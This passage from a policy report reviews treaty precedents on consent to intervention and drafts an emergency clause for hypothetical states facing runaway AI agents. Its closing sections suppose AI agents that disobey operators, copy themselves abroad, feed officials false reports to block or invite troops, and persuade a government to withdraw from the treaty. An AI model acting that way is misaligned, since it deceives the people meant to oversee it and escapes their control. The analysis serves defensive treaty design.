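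| Collective Security Treaty, Article 4 | Aggression, including an armed attack that threatens stability | The members, through their Collective Security Council | Yes |

In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the independence and constitution of Cyprus as it left British rule. If the three could not act together, each could "take action" alone, but only to restore the situation that the treaty had created. On 15 July 1974, the military junta in Greece organised a coup against President Makarios. Turkey's prime minister flew to London two days later to propose joint action, but Britain declined. Turkish troops landed in Cyprus on 20 July.

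Nobody had settled whether "action" included military action. Kareklas (2022), in *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, cites an account based on interviews with Greek negotiators, according to which Turkey wanted the word "military" in the text, Greece objected because of the UN Charter, and they agreed on wording each side could interpret in its own way. Elihu Lauterpacht, a British lawyer, advised the Cypriot government in 1964 that the treaty was valid but gave no right to armed intervention. In 1976, a House of Commons committee concluded that Britain had had a legal right to intervene. Kareklas argues that the treaty did not authorise force and could not lawfully have done so.

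Even as Turkey read it, the treaty allowed intervention only to restore the constitution of 1960. The coup government fell within days, but Turkish forces advanced again in August, took more than a third of the island and have stayed. Turkey, as guarantor, had decided for itself whether the conditions for intervening were met, what the treaty allowed and when its task was complete.

Turkey might still argue that a Greek Cypriot government could not have revoked the guarantee by itself. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs points out that representatives of the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot communities signed the 1960 treaties in their separate capacities. Wippman raises the similar possibility that, in a civil war, no single faction can take back consent that several factions jointly gave for the state.

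The African Union has been much more cautious with its powers. Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* (2022) reported that the Union had never acted under Article 4(h) and that scholars still disagreed about its meaning. The Union came closest in December 2015, when its Peace and Security Council approved 5,000 troops for Burundi, where a disputed presidential term had led to killings. Burundi's government refused the troops, and the next month the Union's heads of state declined to use their power to override it.

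When soldiers in Niger overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023, ECOWAS faced the question of whether a junta can revoke the state's earlier consent to intervention. Four days later ECOWAS gave the soldiers one week to reinstate him or face possible military action, and on 10 August it announced a standby force. Niger had ratified the 1999 protocol, so ECOWAS could argue that the state had already consented. In *More Stick and Less Carrot*, Niyo (2025) suggests restricting, at least for a time, a junta's right to revoke consent that was designed to prevent its own seizure of power. But he also reports the Institut de Droit International's position that a treaty is not enough without a fresh request, which the state may revoke.

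ECOWAS never sent the force. In January 2024 the juntas of Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso announced that they were leaving the bloc. They left a year later, after the notice period in the bloc's founding treaty, and ECOWAS accepted their departure. The Organization of American States had taken the opposite position in 2009. When the government installed by a coup in Honduras tried to withdraw, an official replied that only legitimate governments could do so. The responses may have differed because the Honduran leaders had been in power for about a week and Niger's for six months.

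Kazakhstan made a fresh request for help in January 2022, after protests over fuel prices turned into riots. On 5 January, crowds stormed public buildings and the airport in Almaty, the largest city. That evening President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev appealed to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance. The request got through within hours even though Kazakhstan had cut off most of its internet, and by the next morning the alliance had agreed and the first troops were on their way. About 2,500 came, most of them Russian, mainly to guard important sites, and they had left by 19 January. Tokayev blamed foreign-trained terrorists but published little evidence for this, so it is doubtful that the treaty's condition for intervention was met. But his request would probably have been valid without a treaty, and the treaty mainly made the response faster.

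The alliance had turned down a similar appeal from Kyrgyzstan's interim government in 2010, so a treaty does not guarantee help either. When West African troops have intervened to protect an elected leader in recent years, someone has usually requested them during the crisis, as Barrow did in The Gambia and Benin's government did in 2025, even though the ECOWAS protocol already covered coups. This practice supports the Institut's view. It also means that advance consent to troops is least reliable when a government cannot make a request, which is when Arvenia would want to use it.

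Some of these texts would fit an AI crisis badly because they refer to war crimes or armed attacks, and a crisis caused by runaway payment agents or a computer fault would involve neither. ECOWAS has the widest wording. Article 25 also covers any other situation that its Mediation and Security Council chooses, so the council could already apply it to an AI crisis. *Consent-Based Humanitarian Intervention* calls this wording "dangerously broad", and a member state that fears its neighbours might well agree.

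### How governments ask for technical help

The agreements on technical help are closer to what Arvenia would need. States adopted a convention on assistance in nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Under it, a government that needs help may ask another party directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body. The government must specify the kind of help it wants, and the state it asks must promptly decide whether it can help. Each party names in advance the authorities that may make requests and accept offers, and keeps a contact point available at all times. Unless the two states agree otherwise, the requesting state directs the work on its territory. Either state may ask to end the assistance by written notice after consulting the other.

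Much of this would carry over to an AI crisis with little change. The list of authorised officials is particularly useful, because a helper would not have to work out under pressure who can speak for the state. But the convention depends on a request or an acceptance, and has no rule for a country whose listed authorities have all stopped responding.

Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, the European Union's Cybersecurity Reserve keeps private security firms under contract to help with serious cyber incidents. A member state's cyber crisis authority or emergency response team applies to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and describes the incident and the help it needs. The applicant must receive an answer within 48 hours. An AI agent could copy itself abroad many times during that wait. The application would also probably be sent over a network, which may be the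 one that has failed.

American "hunt forward" teams are the nearest model for Tolmark's engineers. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, has sent them abroad since 2018 to search other governments' networks for intruders. A team goes only where the host government invites it, searches only the networks the host chooses and works beside local staff. One team spent about three months in Albania after Iranian hackers shut down many of the government's online services in 2022. The two governments negotiate the terms privately, so outsiders can rarely check what the host agreed to. The arrangement also depends on the host having time to negotiate.

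### What governments have agreed about AI

No known agreement between governments from 2025 or 2026 appears to contain consent to foreign entry in an AI emergency. The most important new arrangement is between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the subject. The channel could reduce a danger seen in RAND's exercises, in which players who blamed China for an attack prepared for war. But as announced, it is only a means of communication, so an American official could use it to warn Beijing about an AI agent on a Chinese server but would still need China's permission to take any action on the server.

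The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would let inspectors enter suspected AI sites to catch states breaking limits on AI development. A government that had lost control of its own systems could not use the inspection rules to request help from engineers.

### A draft emergency clause

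This report's author drafted the clause below for Arvenia and Tolmark because no government has published one for such a case. The list of officials comes from the nuclear convention, and the idea of a separate rule for a government that nobody can reach comes from Farer. Like Gruetzemacher's containment classes, the clause's grades rise with the harm the measures could do.

> (1) This clause applies when AI systems that run Arvenia's electricity, payments or government messages no longer obey their operators. (2) The President, the Prime Minister, the Speaker of Parliament and the Ambassador to Tolmark may request help, in that order. An official may act alone only if nobody higher on the list has answered two attempts, by different means, over three hours. (3) A request, refusal or withdrawal counts only if the official gives it to a Tolmark diplomat in person, or by voice radio with a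 code word from a sealed paper card. Nobody may enter the code words into a computer. (4) Under Grade 1, up to twelve unarmed engineers may enter the data centre, read its logs, advise its operators and teach them to run services by hand. Any listed official may request this. (5) Under Grade 2, the engineers, or Tolmark's cyber unit from its own offices, may suspend AI agents and disconnect the data centre from networks abroad. The President, the Prime Minister or the Speaker may request this. (6) Under Grade 3, up to two hundred soldiers may secure the data centre and cut its power. The President and the Prime Minister must both request this in person. If one of them is dead or out of reach, the Speaker takes that person's place. (7) If no listed official answers for twelve hours, and the review panel confirms that Tolmark has tried every agreed channel, Tolmark may carry out Grade 1 measures.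 The engineers may also disconnect the data centre from networks abroad. (8) Each permission ends after 72 hours. The officials who may request a measure may renew it in the same way. The panel may renew a permission under (7) once. (9) The President or the Prime Minister may withdraw any permission at any time. Soldiers must then leave and the cyber unit must disconnect at once. The engineers have six hours to hand over their work, but must leave immediately if the official repeats the order on paper before another listed official. (10) Arvenia and Tolmark jointly appoint the panel in advance, choosing three people from other countries. One member must always be in Tolmark's capital. The panel may stop any measure but may not authorise a higher grade. It publishes a report within sixty days.

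Paragraph 7 leaves out soldiers because the Institut holds that a treaty cannot authorise force without a fresh request. If that is right, soldiers who relied on Arvenia's silence would be there illegally. The engineers have a much stronger legal basis, since a treaty can create a right to enter a country unarmed. The list includes disconnecting the foreign networks because this could stop copies of the AI from spreading without interfering with the power grid.

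Arvenia's parliament should approve the clause, even if the constitution does not clearly require it, so that nobody can later claim that a president acting alone signed away the border. The two states should also register it with the United Nations, because under Article 102 of the Charter a state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN body. Registration makes the text public, but the text does not need to include the code words on the cards.

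### If nobody answers

On the Tuesday when Arvenia's ministers are scattered and the telephones are dead, Tolmark starts trying to reach the president, the prime minister and the Speaker at noon, by road and by radio. When none of them has answered by three o'clock, Arvenia's ambassador in Tolmark can request Grade 1 help from the foreign ministry, and the engineers can be at work that evening. Without the clause, the ambassador could have done little more than have the engineers' visas ready.

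If the ambassador is abroad and nobody can find him, the engineers have to wait until midnight. The panel member in Tolmark's capital must first confirm that the search was real, because Tolmark would gain the right to enter by failing to find anyone, and a lazy or dishonest search could fail even if Arvenia's government were not paralysed. But the panel member cannot see what is happening on Arvenia's roads and will largely have to trust reports from Tolmark's officials.

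The clause could also do harm, because disconnecting the data centre from networks abroad might cut off ministers who were about to get a message through to their embassies. The engineers could send someone to the nearest ministry first, but at midnight only a guard may be there.

### If the leaders disagree

In the dispute over the shutdown, the president asked for soldiers and the prime minister forbade them. Grade 3 requires both to consent, so no soldiers are sent. The clause means that a lawyer at Tolmark's embassy no longer has to interpret Arvenia's constitution overnight. However, it does not settle whether the agents should keep running, and either official can still block the help.

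The drafters could let any two of the president, the prime minister and the Speaker decide. An AI trying to keep soldiers out would then have to win over two people instead of one. But an AI trying to bring soldiers in could pick the two who were easiest to deceive, while under the present draft it has to deceive both the president and the prime minister. The better rule depends on whether Arvenia is more afraid of being left without help or of an invasion by mistake, and a small country beside a large one may reasonably choose the present draft.

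The clause works better against the retired general who seized the capital. He is not on the list, so his invitation has no effect under the clause. If he announces that he has cancelled the treaty, Wippman's argument allows Tolmark to ignore him as long as the president is still recognised. Sending soldiers may still be unwise, because they would have to get past two battalions to reach the data centre, and the clause lets them secure one building, not fight for the capital.

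After two years in power the general could give notice and leave the treaty, as Niger's junta left ECOWAS.

### If the AI gets to the officials first

An adversarial AI can learn from the list of officials whom to influence. Suppose that for months the agents have sent the Speaker convincing reports about how well they run the grid. On Tuesday he is the highest official Tolmark can reach. He reads the correct code word over the radio and says that Arvenia needs no help. Because he has answered, the twelve-hour rule never applies. The code word proves who he is, but Tolmark cannot tell from it whether his judgement is sound.

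Arvenia could make this harder by listing someone who has no dealings with the agents, such as a retired judge who reads her news in print. It could also change the names every year. Neither step helps much if the AI can influence whoever chooses the names.

The clause also fails if the agents deceive both leaders. The president and the prime minister may read the same false police report about armed men, meet Tolmark's ambassador in person and sign a valid invitation to the soldiers. The panel might notice that nobody had spoken to the police chief, and the soldiers would have to leave after 72 hours unless someone renewed the request, but until then they could protect the agents from Arvenia's own technicians.

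The hardest case is when a leader withdraws consent under influence. On Thursday morning the engineers are about to isolate the last group of agents when the president, after reading another false report, orders the engineers to leave. They have six hours to do so, and in that time the panel or a colleague may persuade her to check the report. If she repeats the order in writing in front of the Speaker, the engineers must leave at once, with the last group of agents still in place.

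Arvenia could instead give up its right to withdraw consent for the first 72 hours. But if the president tried to withdraw it, Tolmark could not know whether he had been misled or had seen the engineers make a terrible mistake. Lieblich's objection would also apply if the promise covered soldiers. A promise covering only engineers might be lawful, but it would leave Arvenia with only three foreigners to protect it if the engineers were doing harm. Six hours is a compromise, and in some crises it will be too short.

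An AI could avoid all of this by acting earlier. If it persuades Arvenia's government before any crisis that the treaty insults national pride, the government can withdraw from it. No court would look for an AI's influence behind an ordinary political decision, and there might not be any. A one-year notice period like the one in the ECOWAS treaty would at least give parliament time to ask where the idea of withdrawing came from.
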